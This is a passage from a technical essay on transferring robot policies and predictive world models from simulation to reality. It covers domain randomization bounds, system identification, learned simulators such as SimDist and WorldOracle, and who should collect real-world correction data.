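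Training a policy encourages it to retain only the information its task requires. A predictor trained in the same simulators should retain more information about the physics, because anything that affects its future observations helps it predict them, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Rapid adaptation in legged robots

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same inference with a separate component. The system, short for rapid motor adaptation, has a base policy and an adaptation module. As He and Xu describe it, the module estimates a compact summary of the physical conditions from the robot's recent history. The base policy uses this summary to adjust. Kumar and colleagues trained the whole system in simulation and ran it without further training on the A1, a four-legged robot. It walked on sand, pebbles, stairs and slippery ground, and adapted to new conditions within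 a fraction of a second.

He and Xu also describe a 2020 system that first trained a "teacher" policy with direct access to the simulated terrain. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher using only past readings from the robot's joint and body sensors. The student could control a real four-legged robot across varied terrain. In 2024, another group used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to control a humanoid robot outdoors. The network adapted similarly, adjusting to disturbances without any change to its weights.

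In such a project, the student's log is better than the teacher's for training a predictor. The teacher's actions depend on terrain information missing from the predictor's input, so the teacher's log has the same problem as the log of an agent that can read μ. The student's log avoids this problem because the student acts only on its own history.

### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, calculate how much a policy trained in this way can lose in the real world. They assume a set of M simulators, one of which matches reality exactly, though nobody knows which one. An episode lasts H steps, and the most a policy can lose is H. Training is ideal, in that it finds the policy with the highest average reward over all M simulators, π_DR. This policy may use its whole history. The sim-to-real gap is the difference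 between the best possible reward in the real world and the reward that π_DR obtains there:

Gap(π_DR) = V*_real − V_real(π_DR).

An example shows why the policy needs memory. Suppose two simulated tables have friction coefficients μ = 0.2 and μ = 0.8, and a robot must slide one box after another to a mark 20 cm away. The right speed is 0.89 m/s on the slippery table and 1.77 m/s on the other. A policy without memory cannot use earlier results to choose a speed, so it will miss at least half the time on one of the tables, even if it chooses between the two speeds at random. A policy with memory misses at most once, because the first result reveals which table it is using.

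In the general case, Chen and colleagues prove that for some constant *c*,

Gap(π_DR) ≤ c · D · √(M³ H log(MH)).

D is the largest expected number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from any state to any other. If an episode becomes 100 times as long, the bound on the total loss grows by a factor of only a little over 10, so the bound on the loss per step falls. If every pair of simulators differs by some minimum amount in at least one situation, the total loss grows even more slowly, with a power of log H. Without that condition, in some cases every policy's total loss grows at least as fast as √H.

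Nobody knows what π_DR does, so the proof compares it with another policy. Suppose this other policy has memory and loses at most C in every simulator, perhaps by first running tests to find out which simulator it is in. Since π_DR has the highest average reward, its average loss is also at most C, and its losses across all M simulators add up to at most MC. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the simulator that matches reality is also at most MC.

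The bound is very loose. With D = 10, M = 10 and *c* = 1, it is lower than the largest possible loss only when episodes exceed about 1.7 million steps. For a continuous range such as 0.2 to 0.8, the bound involves dividing by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real world. If ten parameters must each land within a particular tenth of their range, this probability is one in ten billion. Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters and still succeeded, presumably because most of them hardly affected the task.

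A predictor has a much stronger guarantee. If M simulators are equally likely and ξ* is the one that matches reality, the average over all of them gives any sequence of observations at least 1/M of the probability that ξ* gives it. The predictor's total loss on real data is therefore at most log M greater than the loss of a predictor that knew ξ* from the start:

−log p(o_1, …, o_T) ≤ −log p_{ξ*}(o_1, …, o_T) + log M.

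The extra loss is at most 2.3 for ten simulators and 6.9 for a thousand, however long the predictor is used. This bound is a standard property of Bayesian averages and holds if training has found the exact average. It covers only predictions about actions that people or machines actually took. If everybody pushes gently, the predictor can satisfy the bound and still be unsure what a hard push would do.

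Unlike the guarantee for predictors, Chen and colleagues' guarantee requires a limit on D, because a policy might do something irreversible before it has found out which simulator it is in. Without that limit, the gap can grow in proportion to H. A predictor does not act, so it cannot make such a mistake, but it also cannot run the tests that distinguish one simulator from another.

### When no simulator in the range is right

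Both guarantees assume that the real world is somewhere in the set. Suppose the table is wet and the real μ is 0.1. A push at 1 m/s sends the box 51 cm, twice as far as in any of the simulators. Even the prediction from the closest setting, μ = 0.2, is wrong by 51 standard errors. But Bayes' rule only compares the settings with each other, so almost all the weight goes to 0.2. The remaining uncertainty in μ is less than 0.0001, about a hundred times smaller than when the true value lay within the range. For a push at 2 m/s, the predictor then gives 102 cm with almost no uncertainty, but the box slides 204 cm.

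A real network might respond differently to a 51 cm slide, since its training included no such history. Developers can guard against this by setting an alarm for observations to which the predictor assigned an extremely low probability. They can also give the model another possible explanation for surprises, such as sensor noise of varying strength, so that it stays less certain. Akkaya and colleagues did something similar when they used randomly generated neural networks to disturb the simulated hand, to stand in for physical effects they hadn't modelled.

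Extending the range down to 0.05 would be enough for the wet table, but randomizing parameters, like tuning them, cannot make up for a missing mechanism. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Sim-to-Real* with Minitaur, the four-legged robot that needed a better motor model. They trained 100 trotting controllers in each of three ways: in a standard simulator, in the same simulator with random shoves, and in an improved simulator with random shoves. They then ran the best three from each group on the real robot. All nine performed well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulator did about as well on the robot as in simulation.

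The standard simulator did not model how a real motor's torque levels off as the current rises, or the delay before the robot's commands take effect. Controllers trained without either of these did not work on the robot. This test used random shoves instead of random parameters, although Tan and colleagues found that both had similar effects. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) reports a test of random parameters, using one simulator in place of the real world. The researchers varied the same 25 parameters over the same ranges as Tan and colleagues, but used a simplified motor. In a simulator with a more realistic motor, the robot tended to sink to the ground.

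Once the simulator was good enough, randomization helped the real robot. However, controllers trained with it had lower average scores in simulation, although they performed more consistently across conditions, so Tan and colleagues recommend using it only when necessary. They improved the results further by giving the controllers four sensor readings instead of twelve, which left fewer ways for the simulated readings to differ from the real ones. A predictor may not be able to leave out the other sensors, because its users may want to know what those sensors will show.

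### Measuring instead of guessing

Developers could also measure the real system and train at the measured values. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compares this with randomization on a simulated pendulum whose mass and length were hidden from the learner. Scores are negative, and higher is better. A policy trained at the wrong default values scored −771, and randomizing over a wide range that included the true values raised the score only to −749. Estimating the values from five test runs on the target pendulum raised it to about −420, and ten runs raised it to −344. More runs made little difference, and randomizing around the estimate made the results worse.

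The experiment favours measurement in several ways. Only two parameters were unknown, and some setting of the simulator matched the target exactly. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful when the simulator lacks a mechanism. They also used a standard learning algorithm, whose policies normally receive only the current state, so their policy probably could not infer the pendulum's parameters while acting. A policy with memory might have done much better over the wide range.

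The best policies did not need accurate estimates. After 50 test runs, the estimated mass and length were still off by 0.64 on average, compared with 1.12 for the defaults. Here again, the performance gap that Aljalbout and colleagues define is a poor measure of the reality gap.

There are few careful comparisons of this kind. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, including transfer between tasks and between robots. Most of the papers isolated the effect of whatever they transferred, but only 15 also reported how much their results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

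Developers usually base their ranges on real measurements. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart, weighed and measured its pieces, and added small safety margins. A language model can also propose the ranges, and according to He and Xu, DrEureka does this as well as human designers. But the model's sense of which ranges are plausible comes largely from measurements that people have made and written about. The general recipe in the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues ends with testing the policy in the real environment, adjusting the simulator and training again.

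More simulated pushes cannot narrow a range, because the computer draws μ for each push from the distribution the developers chose. The weights p(ξ | h_t) change only when the history includes a real-world observation. For the sliding box, one real push is enough. A person can make the push and give the predictor a record of the speed and distance.

That push can be a safe one. Pushing a cup near its base is enough to measure the friction under it, which the predictor can use to work out whether a push near the rim would tip the cup over. But if friction changes with speed, a slow push doesn't reveal how the cup will respond to a fast one, so somebody has to push it fast to find out. A walking robot gets this kind of information all the time because each step tests the ground, while a predictor without a body gets it only when a person or another machine acts and passes on the result.

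## Correcting the model with real data, and who collects it

Developers can use real measurements to correct a predictor either by improving the simulator before it produces the training data or by training the predictor further after it has learned from simulated data. In both cases, a person or machine has to act on real objects and record what happens, and the choice of actions determines which errors the recordings can reveal.

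### Fitting the simulator's parameters

System identification starts from recordings of the real machine. For each recorded step, the developers give the simulator the real observation and action and compare its next observation with the real one. They then search for the parameter values ξ that make the total difference smallest:

ξ̂ = argmin_ξ Σ_t ‖o_{t+1} − f_ξ(o_t, a_t)‖²,

where f_ξ(o_t, a_t) is the observation that the simulator computes with parameters ξ.

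Rizvi and Tomar used a simple version of this method in a pendulum study that compared it with randomization. Their stand-in for the real world was a pendulum with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the simulator's default for both was 1.0. In each test run, a program applied random torques to the pendulum and recorded noisy measurements of its speed. A search over 3,721 combinations of mass and length then found the pair that best predicted each measurement from the previous one.

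The number of test runs needed depends on how noisy the sensors are. The main experiment needed about ten, but with half the noise about five were enough, and with twice the noise it took closer to fifty. How much the runs help depends on how wrong the defaults are. Fifty runs improved the score by 434 points in the main experiment, but by only 29 when the true mass and length were 1.5 and 1.2. Without any test runs, randomizing around the defaults clearly helped only when the true values were even further from them, at 2.5 and 2.0.

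More runs do not remove every error. The simulator also takes the noisy speed measurements as inputs when it predicts the next speed, which biases the fit. This is one reason the estimates were still well off after fifty runs.

Rizvi and Tomar advise developers to measure the parameters they can and keep randomization for the uncertainty that remains. They discuss two studies that seem to disagree. One found that adapting a simulator to the task can work better than matching the real physics. The other found that applying random forces during training can work about as well as adapting to the real system as the robot acts. In both studies, no simulator settings could reproduce the real system. The first finding doesn't help a predictor much, because a simulator adapted to produce good policies may still simulate the effects of an action incorrectly.

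Developers can also fit the range over which they randomize. A method called SimOpt starts with a distribution over simulators, p_φ(ξ), where φ stands for its centre and width. It compares simulated rollouts with real ones and changes φ to reduce the average distance D between them:

min_φ E_{ξ∼p_φ} [ D(rollout in simulator ξ, real rollout) ].

According to He and Xu, SimOpt needs no measure of success on the real robot. BayRn does need one, because it looks for the distribution whose policies score best in reality. SimOpt suits a predictor better, since it fits the simulator to what happened. DROPO fits the distribution to a small set of existing recordings, so nobody has to run the robot again.

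### Replacing the parts that are wrong

A neural network trained on real recordings can sometimes supply a mechanism that the simulator lacks, as the learned motor model did for ANYmal. The rest of that simulator still used ordinary physics.

ASAP, a method for training humanoid robots, keeps all of the simulator's equations and corrects the actions that go into them. With *s* for the robot's state and δ for a learned correction, the simulator computes

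s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t + δ(s_t, a_t)).

If a real motor delivers only 90% of the torque it should, δ learns to reduce each simulated command by a tenth, so the simulated robot falls short in the same way. The developers of δ trained it on real rollouts of a Unitree G1 humanoid, then continued training the robot's policies in the corrected simulator. He and Xu also describe a racing drone that beat human world champions after training in simulation with corrections from real flights.

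ASAP's correction can change only what the robot's motors do, so it would be a poor way to represent a cup whose rubber foot grips less at higher speeds. A predictor still benefits from any correction inside the simulator, because the correction changes its training data. It gains nothing from the related technique of adding a corrective policy to a robot's controller, because that doesn't fix the simulator's errors.

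Scans of real places can correct a simulator's geometry and appearance. RialTo turns a scanned scene into a simulated copy with working doors and drawers, adds human demonstrations, and trains a policy there by reinforcement learning. He and Xu report that this raised robustness across eight tasks by more than 67 percentage points over a policy that only imitated people. But scans like those used by RialTo and SplatSim record what a cup looks like, not the friction between its base and the table, and He and Xu caution that better images do not remove errors in simulated contact.

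An older result, from RCAN, suggests how much real data simulation can save. RCAN translates varied images into a single plain style, so that real images look like the simulated ones a policy was trained on. A grasping policy trained this way succeeded in 70% of real attempts without any training on real data. Training it on 5,000 real grasps removed most of the failures and raised its success rate to 91%. That was comparable to a policy trained on 580,000 real attempts, with about 99% less real data.

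Claims that a robot needed no real data usually omit the data used to build the simulator. The company World Labs writes in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that its robots learn complex tasks "with zero real-world training data", but it records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task to build each simulation.

### Learning the whole simulator from recordings

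Developers can train a simulator on videos of a real robot together with its commands, without writing any physics equations by hand. This avoids the work of modeling cloth or friction, but the simulator inherits any gaps and confounders in the recordings.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such simulators against reality. The team recorded 335 episodes of robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each simulator received the first image and the recorded actions, and had to predict the rest of the episode. The episodes with human operators lasted about two minutes, and around 40% of the attempts in them failed, so a simulator could not do well by always predicting success.

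The simulators were much better at predicting the arm than the object it handled, and all seven showed a gap in this direction. On a 0-to-100 scale of how closely predicted positions matched real ones, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the object, while Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. This gap would be expected if the models had learned mainly to draw the arm where the commands put it. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, but the object's motion depends on friction, grip and the exact point of contact.

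In one fruit-picking episode, the real gripper closed on nothing, but the simulator showed it lifting the fruit. In another task, the predicted arm moved almost exactly like the real one, but the drawer the real arm had closed stayed open in the prediction. Duan and colleagues score such outcomes separately by having a vision-language model check statements like "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". People who compared pairs of predictions agreed with the benchmark's scores about 90% of the time.

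| Model, tested on the AgiBot G2 robot | Correct outcomes, first 30 s | Correct outcomes, whole episode | Matching positions, first 30 s | Matching positions, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

GE-Sim 2.0 did best, possibly because it receives the arm's planned position drawn on the image instead of as a list of numbers. It had also trained on an earlier robot from the same manufacturer.

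When a model predicts a grasp that never happened, its mistake resembles that of the model trained on the careful operator's pushes. If almost every recording of a gripper closing near a fruit ends with the fruit in the air, a model can fit the data well by predicting that the gripper always lifts the fruit. To counter this, Duan and colleagues made sure that about 20% of the attempts in their own training recordings were failed or clumsy. The models still made these mistakes, but they had also been trained on other data beforehand.

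Two other projects report much better results. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) had a person steer a two-armed robot for about six hours per task. The person played with the objects instead of only demonstrating the task, which produced about 600 short recordings. The researchers trained a separate video model for each task. People then produced new demonstrations by moving a control device over an empty table while watching a mug and a plate in the model's video.

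With two training methods, policies trained on 100 of these generated demonstrations did about as well on the real robot as policies trained on 100 real ones. The average scores were 87.9% with generated demonstrations and 90.3% with real ones for the first method, and 76.2% and 73.6% for the second. A third method, π0.5, did noticeably better with real data, scoring 73.1% with generated demonstrations and 88.8% with real ones. Each result on a real task comes from only ten attempts, so small differences mean little.

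Wang, Syed and colleagues also ran policies both in the model and on the robot. Across four tasks, the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.85 to 0.99. That is good enough to choose the better of two policies, but it doesn't show that the model's scores are accurate. If a simulator added ten points to every policy's real score, the correlation would be perfect even though every score was wrong. On three of the four tasks, policies tended to score slightly higher in the model than on the robot.

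*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) presents the 3D World Simulator, which predicts images, the positions of points in space, and touch at the robot's fingertips. It learned each of six tasks from about two hours of recordings made by human operators. After training on a separate collection of 198 everyday objects, it could also plan for objects that were not in its training data.

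Over 200 steps, the 3D World Simulator predicted the handled object's position with errors about 28% smaller than the best alternative's, but still about one and a half times as large as its own errors for the whole scene. In the same comparison, the Interactive World Simulator's images scored 12.6 decibels for similarity to the real ones. It had scored 25.8 in its developers' own tests, which used different tasks and three times as much data for each. A learned simulator's accuracy evidently depends a great deal on the recordings and the test.

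The results do not contradict WorldOracle's. The Interactive World Simulator learned one task at a time, with some of the robot's movements restricted, and its developers tested policies from starting positions like those in the training data. Their comparison with real video covered 19 seconds. WorldOracle used recordings six times as long, with many failures, and tested predictions of each attempt's outcome. The newer system has the same weakness outside its training data. Wang, Chou and colleagues warn visitors to their online demonstration that the cloth "will look strange" if they move the arms to positions the training data doesn't cover.

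Few tests would reveal such problems. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of 160 benchmarks, found only four that connect a model's predictions to actions that a robot then carries out, and almost none that test what would have happened after a different action. Checking whether a model's images look realistic is not a good substitute. A predicted sequence can look convincing and still break the laws of motion badly enough to make a robot fail, according to another survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026).

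### Pretraining in simulation, then half an hour in reality

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek et al., 2026) describes the method closest to the pipeline examined here. The method, SimDist, trains a world model entirely on the actions of agents in a physics simulator, then corrects part of that model with real data.

1. An expert policy learns the task by reinforcement learning, with access to the simulator's exact state. The developers also save several half-trained versions of this policy and its value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from any state.
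2. These policies generate deliberately varied data. Half the time a half-trained version is in control, and bursts of random noise disturb the actions, so the data includes mistakes and recoveries.
3. A world model trains on this data. Its encoder compresses each observation into a list of 64 numbers, *z*. Its dynamics part predicts future values of *z* from a sequence of actions, and two further parts predict the reward and the value.
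4. The real robot acts by planning with the model. After each batch of attempts, the developers retrain the dynamics part on what happened and leave the encoder, reward and value parts frozen.

For a robot arm, the second step produced 100,000 simulated attempts per task, and only about 36% of the actions were the expert's undisturbed choices. For a four-legged robot, it produced about 100 million steps in seven hours on a single graphics card.

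While acting, the robot samples several hundred possible action sequences and predicts T steps ahead for each. It scores a sequence by the predicted rewards *r̂* plus the predicted value *v̂* of the situation at the end:

R = Σ_{i=0}^{T−1} γ^i r̂_{t+i} + γ^T v̂_{t+T}.

The robot then averages the sequences, giving the high-scoring ones more weight, carries out the result, and plans again at the next step. The four-legged robot does this 50 times a second, planning half a second ahead.

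The correction uses only the difference between what the dynamics part predicted and what the encoder makes of the real observation:

L = Σ_i ‖ẑ_{t+i+1} − E(o_{t+i+1})‖².

Levy and colleagues freeze the other parts because they expect them to remain valid in reality. When a robot is inserting a peg, for example, a peg near the hole is better than one far away, both in the simulator and on a real table. The reward and value estimates don't have to be exact as long as they rank situations correctly. But the simulator and reality differ in what a given motor command does. The loss also contains no reward, so nobody has to measure success to correct the model.

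#### Results on real robots

The four-legged robot had to cross a Teflon-covered slope with its feet wrapped in plastic, and then a stack of soft foam pads. Levy and colleagues made fifteen attempts at each, at three speeds. The two reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison, IQL and RLPD, retrained the robot's policy on the same amount of real data.

| | Teflon slope | Foam |
|---|---|---|
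| SimDist before any real data | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Policy imitating the simulated expert | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| SimDist after real data | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| IQL | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| RLPD | 0 of 15 | Stopped because the robot became unstable |

The paper's summary puts the real data at 15 to 30 minutes, but these two results took 36 and 32 minutes. The robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole and screw a leg into a table. After roughly 100 real attempts per task, SimDist's success rates were typically about twice those of any alternative, including policies trained on 100 human demonstrations.

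The model's predictions improved along with the robot's behaviour. The developers had kept a recording from the slope out of training, and the model's average loss on it fell from 0.076 to 0.019. Before training on the real data, the model predicted that a foot would hold on the Teflon when it was about to slip, but afterwards it predicted the slip.

These tests involved errors that would have been hard to correct by parameter fitting alone. The simulated friction coefficients ranged from 0.2 to 1.2, but the coefficient for plastic on Teflon is usually well below 0.2. The simulator did not model soft foam at all. A neural network can learn a mechanism that was missing from the simulator, because its predictions don't have to correspond to any setting of the simulator's parameters. But half an hour of data from one slope doesn't show whether the retrained model still predicts well on an ordinary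 floor. He and Xu recommend testing for this loss of accuracy whenever a model adapts to new conditions.

#### What made it work

Levy and colleagues repeated the pretraining with parts of the method removed and tested the results in simulation.

| | Peg inserted | Table leg attached | Walking reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90% | 85% | 22.8 |
| Half the simulated data | 72% | 61% | 22.7 |
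| A tenth of the simulated data | 6% | 2% | 19.4 |
| The expert's data only | 10% | 5% | 16.7 |
| Also trained to reproduce its observations | 32% | 21% | 23.3 |

Data from the expert alone was almost useless for the arm, even though there was just as much of it. A planner evaluates many bad actions, and a model trained without examples of them cannot predict that they will turn out badly. This agrees with the results for Plan2Explore and the careful operator, and is probably the most useful finding here for anyone who wants only the predictor.

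The last row is less encouraging, because the arm's success rate fell by about two thirds when the developers also trained SimDist's model to reproduce the camera images. The model otherwise predicts only a compressed description that keeps what matters for the task and can leave out the rest. A predictor meant for many kinds of questions cannot leave out so much. However, the test measured success at planning, so a model trained to reproduce images may still be better at predicting what a camera will see.

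In two further tests on the real arm, the developers retrained parts they had otherwise kept frozen. When they also retrained the encoder, the robot stopped succeeding altogether, because the reward and value parts could no longer use the encoder's output. When they retrained the value part, it lost much of what it had learned in simulation. But freezing also limits the robot, which cannot improve further once the frozen value part no longer distinguishes good situations from slightly better ones.

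SimDist is an impressive way to correct a predictor, but it keeps agency inside a simulator only until the last step, when the robot collects the real data itself by planning towards a goal with the model it is correcting. The data needn't be collected this way, because the loss needs only observations and actions. Levy and colleagues point out that demonstrations or aimless play would also work. When they added 20 human demonstrations and also retrained the part of the model that suggests actions, the arm did even better.

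### Who acts on the real objects

| Who or what acts | Cost in the examples | What the data covers | Agency in the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| People steering the robot | Two to six hours per task for a learned simulator | Whatever the operators try | The operators' own |
| A program of fixed test motions | Five to fifty runs for the pendulum | Whatever the designer thought of testing | Almost none |
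| Nobody new, because logs exist | Almost nothing | Whatever somebody once recorded, perhaps on another machine | None beyond what produced the logs |
| A robot planning with the model | About half an hour for SimDist's four-legged robot | Situations that its plans lead to | Goal-directed action by a machine |

Collecting data with human operators is affordable for one task but expensive for many. He and Xu report that the roughly 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, a general robot policy, took 17 months to collect with 13 robots. Operators also bring back the problem of hidden knowledge, since they see and feel things that the sensors do not record. Instructions can reduce this problem. For example, an operator who follows a random list of push heights produces data as free of confounding as the coin toss does. Operators can also fail on purpose, which supplies data on failures that a careful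 operator would avoid.

Fixed test motions avoid confounding entirely because they don't depend on anything that happens. They are not always safe, and Rizvi and Tomar mention the risk of running random torques on real hardware. They can also be wasteful. Suppose a rubber-footed cup has a base radius of 3 cm and an unknown friction coefficient between 0.4 and 1.2. A push then tips the cup only above some height between 2.5 and 7.5 cm. Ten pushes at 9 cm would all tip it and ten careful pushes at 2 cm would all fail to, so neither set would narrow that range. Ten pushes at heights spaced evenly across the range would narrow it to an interval of 0.45 cm.

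A better method is to push halfway between the highest push known to slide the cup and the lowest known to tip it. If the cup always behaves the same way, four such pushes narrow the range to 0.31 cm. Each push depends on the result of the last, but a very simple program or a person with a ruler can follow the rule. Choosing informative actions therefore doesn't always require an agent with goals in the world. For a more complicated machine, the predictor could calculate which test would reduce its uncertainty most, and people could then decide whether to perform it, as in the cycle of proposed experiments that Bengio and colleagues foresaw.

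Existing logs carry the least risk, but they may not match the robot or its surroundings. The researchers recorded their own training data for one of WorldOracle's robots, on the same tasks used in the test. For the other, a two-armed robot called YAM, they used a large public dataset of different scenes. GE-Sim 2.0's overall score for the first 30 seconds was 73.9 on the first robot and 65.8 on YAM. Duan and colleagues suspect that the mismatched data lowered the YAM score, though they warn that the robots also differ in other ways.

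The best argument for letting the robot collect its own data is that a planner finds errors that nobody else would think to look for. For example, the planner that searched for the highest safe push chose one that tips a real cup. If the robot makes that push and the developers retrain the model on the result, that corrects the error that misled the planner. An operator who always pushes at 2 cm would never produce that record. The argument is weaker for a predictor that only answers people's questions, because the important errors are then the ones that affect its answers. People can catch some of these themselves by testing a prediction before they rely on it.

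How much agency a planning robot reintroduces depends on the robot. The one in SimDist had a single narrow task, half an hour and a few metres of floor, so it could do only a small fraction of what an AI system with internet access could. But the method isn't limited to such cases, and there is more reason to use it as tasks get longer and more complicated.

For some machines, the choice of collector is narrower than the table suggests. A person can push a cup at whatever height the predictor selects, but can't set the positions of twelve leg joints 50 times a second. Levy and colleagues had no way to collect human demonstrations for their four-legged robot. A fixed sequence of commands wouldn't work for long either, because the robot falls over unless it responds to each slip. Collecting data on how it walks on Teflon therefore requires running a controller on the real machine whose goal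 is to keep the robot upright. That controller could be much simpler than SimDist's planner, but it would still have to pursue a goal in the real world.

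## Which kinds of interaction simulators can teach

SimDist's walking robot needed only about half an hour of real data. A model that predicts how customers talk to a shop assistant would need much more, because simulators model customers less accurately than they model robot legs. How good a simulator can be depends mainly on whether anyone knows the rules that determine what an action does, and whether a computer can apply them fast enough to produce millions of examples.

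Go and formal proofs meet both conditions, but chemistry often meets only the first. Physicists know the equations that govern molecules, but an exact description of *n* interacting particles with two possible states each takes 2ⁿ numbers, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 particles. Chemists therefore use approximations, and even those can take hours to produce one result. A predictor trained on a few thousand such results can quickly estimate the results of similar calculations, as in the scheme LeCun describes, but it inherits the errors of the approximation.

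### Walking

Legged robots are well suited to simulation. The manufacturer knows the size and mass of every part, the parts barely bend, and the robot touches its surroundings mostly with its feet. Learning to walk on the real machine would also be slow and destructive. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that this training would typically take tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous operation, with people constantly supervising and resetting the robot. Nearly all modern research on legged movement therefore starts in simulation.

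In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of robots at once on graphics hardware. Even at real-time speed, a thousand simulated robots gather almost three years of experience in a day. According to He and Xu, the four-legged ANYmal learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the results transferred to the real robot.

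Humanoids are harder to control because they have more joints and fall over more easily. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) nevertheless trained walking policies in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. During training, they varied the simulated physics and terrain and shoved the simulated robots. They then ran the policies on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

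These successes make the simulators look more accurate than they are, because a walking policy can correct each slip as it happens. A model predicting where the robot will be in ten seconds gets no such corrections, so mistakes like the one SimDist's model made about Teflon matter more.

Success rates are lower when a humanoid also has to handle objects. *Zero-HLM* (2026) reports tests of a real humanoid that had to walk somewhere and then manipulate something. GR00T N1.7, a general robot model, succeeded in 43.3% of attempts after training on 100 simulated demonstrations and 46.7% after training on 100 real ones, so most of the failures had some cause other than the use of simulated data. On one task, the researchers also tested both versions in simulation. The version trained on simulated data succeeded in 39 of 100 simulated attempts and 7 of 20 real ones, compared with 31 of 100 and 8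 of 20 for the version trained on real data. With so few real attempts, these differences could easily be chance.

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practices each of ten household and industrial tasks for five episodes. It keeps only the notes and code it has written, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. A good score shows that a language model can learn to operate a simulated robot, but not how well it would operate a real G1.

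Language models have also controlled real robot arms. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes tests run by the robotics company XDOF. Across 16 tasks with 30 attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. AI models for robots often do well at simple grasping and placing, but succeed less often when a task involves complicated contact, tools or soft objects. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to unfold a T-shirt, after models had failed in all 143 earlier attempts.

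### Touch, cloth and soft materials

Aljalbout and colleagues note that most robot simulators treat all objects as perfectly rigid. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid cup. A cloth represented by a 30-by-30 grid of points needs 2,700 numbers, and folds hide many of the points. A camera image also doesn't show how stiff or slippery the fabric is.

Simulating touch is also difficult because the force on a fingertip can change suddenly and depends on microscopic features of the surface. The standard files that describe robots to a simulator do not record these features, as He and Xu point out. Engineers have workable equations for the stretching and bending of many materials, but only rough ones for how soft surfaces stick and slip.

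He and Xu expect randomization to be less reliable for touch than for vision. This is plausible because varying a simulator's parameters cannot make up for a wrong formula for contact forces. However, no controlled study has tested their prediction. Researchers could do so by training the same system with and without randomized touch, then testing both versions on the same real objects.

Some developers avoid part of the problem by turning touch into images. An optical touch sensor films a soft pad as it deforms against an object. A program called TACTO simulates such images quickly enough to use in training. Another system translates real touch images into the simulated style, much as RCAN does for ordinary photographs. He and Xu judge that transfer for touch is about as advanced as transfer for vision was in 2018.

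Researchers have measured transfer for cloth more often. He and Xu describe four experiments, each of which used simulation to teach something different:

| What the simulator taught | Result with real cloth |
|---|---|
| A whole policy, with random appearance and physics (2018) | About 90% success on the easiest task, 47% at hanging and 40% at diagonal folding |
| Imitation of a program that pulls corners and knows the cloth's exact shape (2020) | 83–95% coverage when spreading out fabric, in 180 trials |
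| Recognition of the same point on a fabric in different images (2021) | 80.3% average success on ten tasks |
| A motion that stretches and flings the cloth (2022) | More than four times the result of a slower method, after further training on the real robot |

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so we can't tell from them which method is best. He and Xu conclude that the gap narrowed most when researchers changed what they transferred, and least when they randomized more. The first policy transferred its visual perception and large movements, but not an understanding of how the material behaves.

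That is more encouraging for someone building a robot than for someone building a predictor. Pulling the corners of a cloth spreads it out whether the fabric is stiff or limp, so a robot can succeed without predicting the folds. But where the hem lands after a fling depends on the properties that the simulator gets wrong. A predictor would need recordings of real fabric, preferably including the material it will be asked about.

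### Software

A program's rules are its code, so a test environment can often run the target program itself. Meta's Code World Model, for instance, learned from the results of running real Python functions. But what a program does also depends on data, other users and outside services. A copy of a hotel's booking software runs the same code as the original, but it lacks tonight's list of free rooms, other customers who might take the last room while the agent is typing, and a real bank that might refuse the card.

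Outsiders usually can't copy a commercial website's code, so they have to build a replica that looks and behaves like the site. *WebHarbor* (2026) presents 153 such replicas, which coding agents built and volunteers checked. The checking was necessary because, in a pilot study of 26 replicas, 13 had visual defects, such as images that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had functions that were broken or too shallow. The finished replicas still approximate interactive maps and live tickers or replace them with static versions.

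Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 percentage points higher on replicas than on the live versions of the same sites. Some of the live tasks had become impossible, so the replicas weren't necessarily easier by that much. The team found that 22% of the tasks in the live benchmark, WebVoyager, were out of date because the websites had changed. The agents ranked in the same order in both settings.

The WebHarbor team also trained a 4-billion-parameter agent entirely in the replicas, then tested it on live sites. They compared it with OpenWebRL-4B, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model on live websites.

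| | Average on two live-site benchmarks | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.6 | 26.1 |
| After training on live sites | 70.6 | 20.4 |
| After training in replicas | 75.8 | 28.8 |

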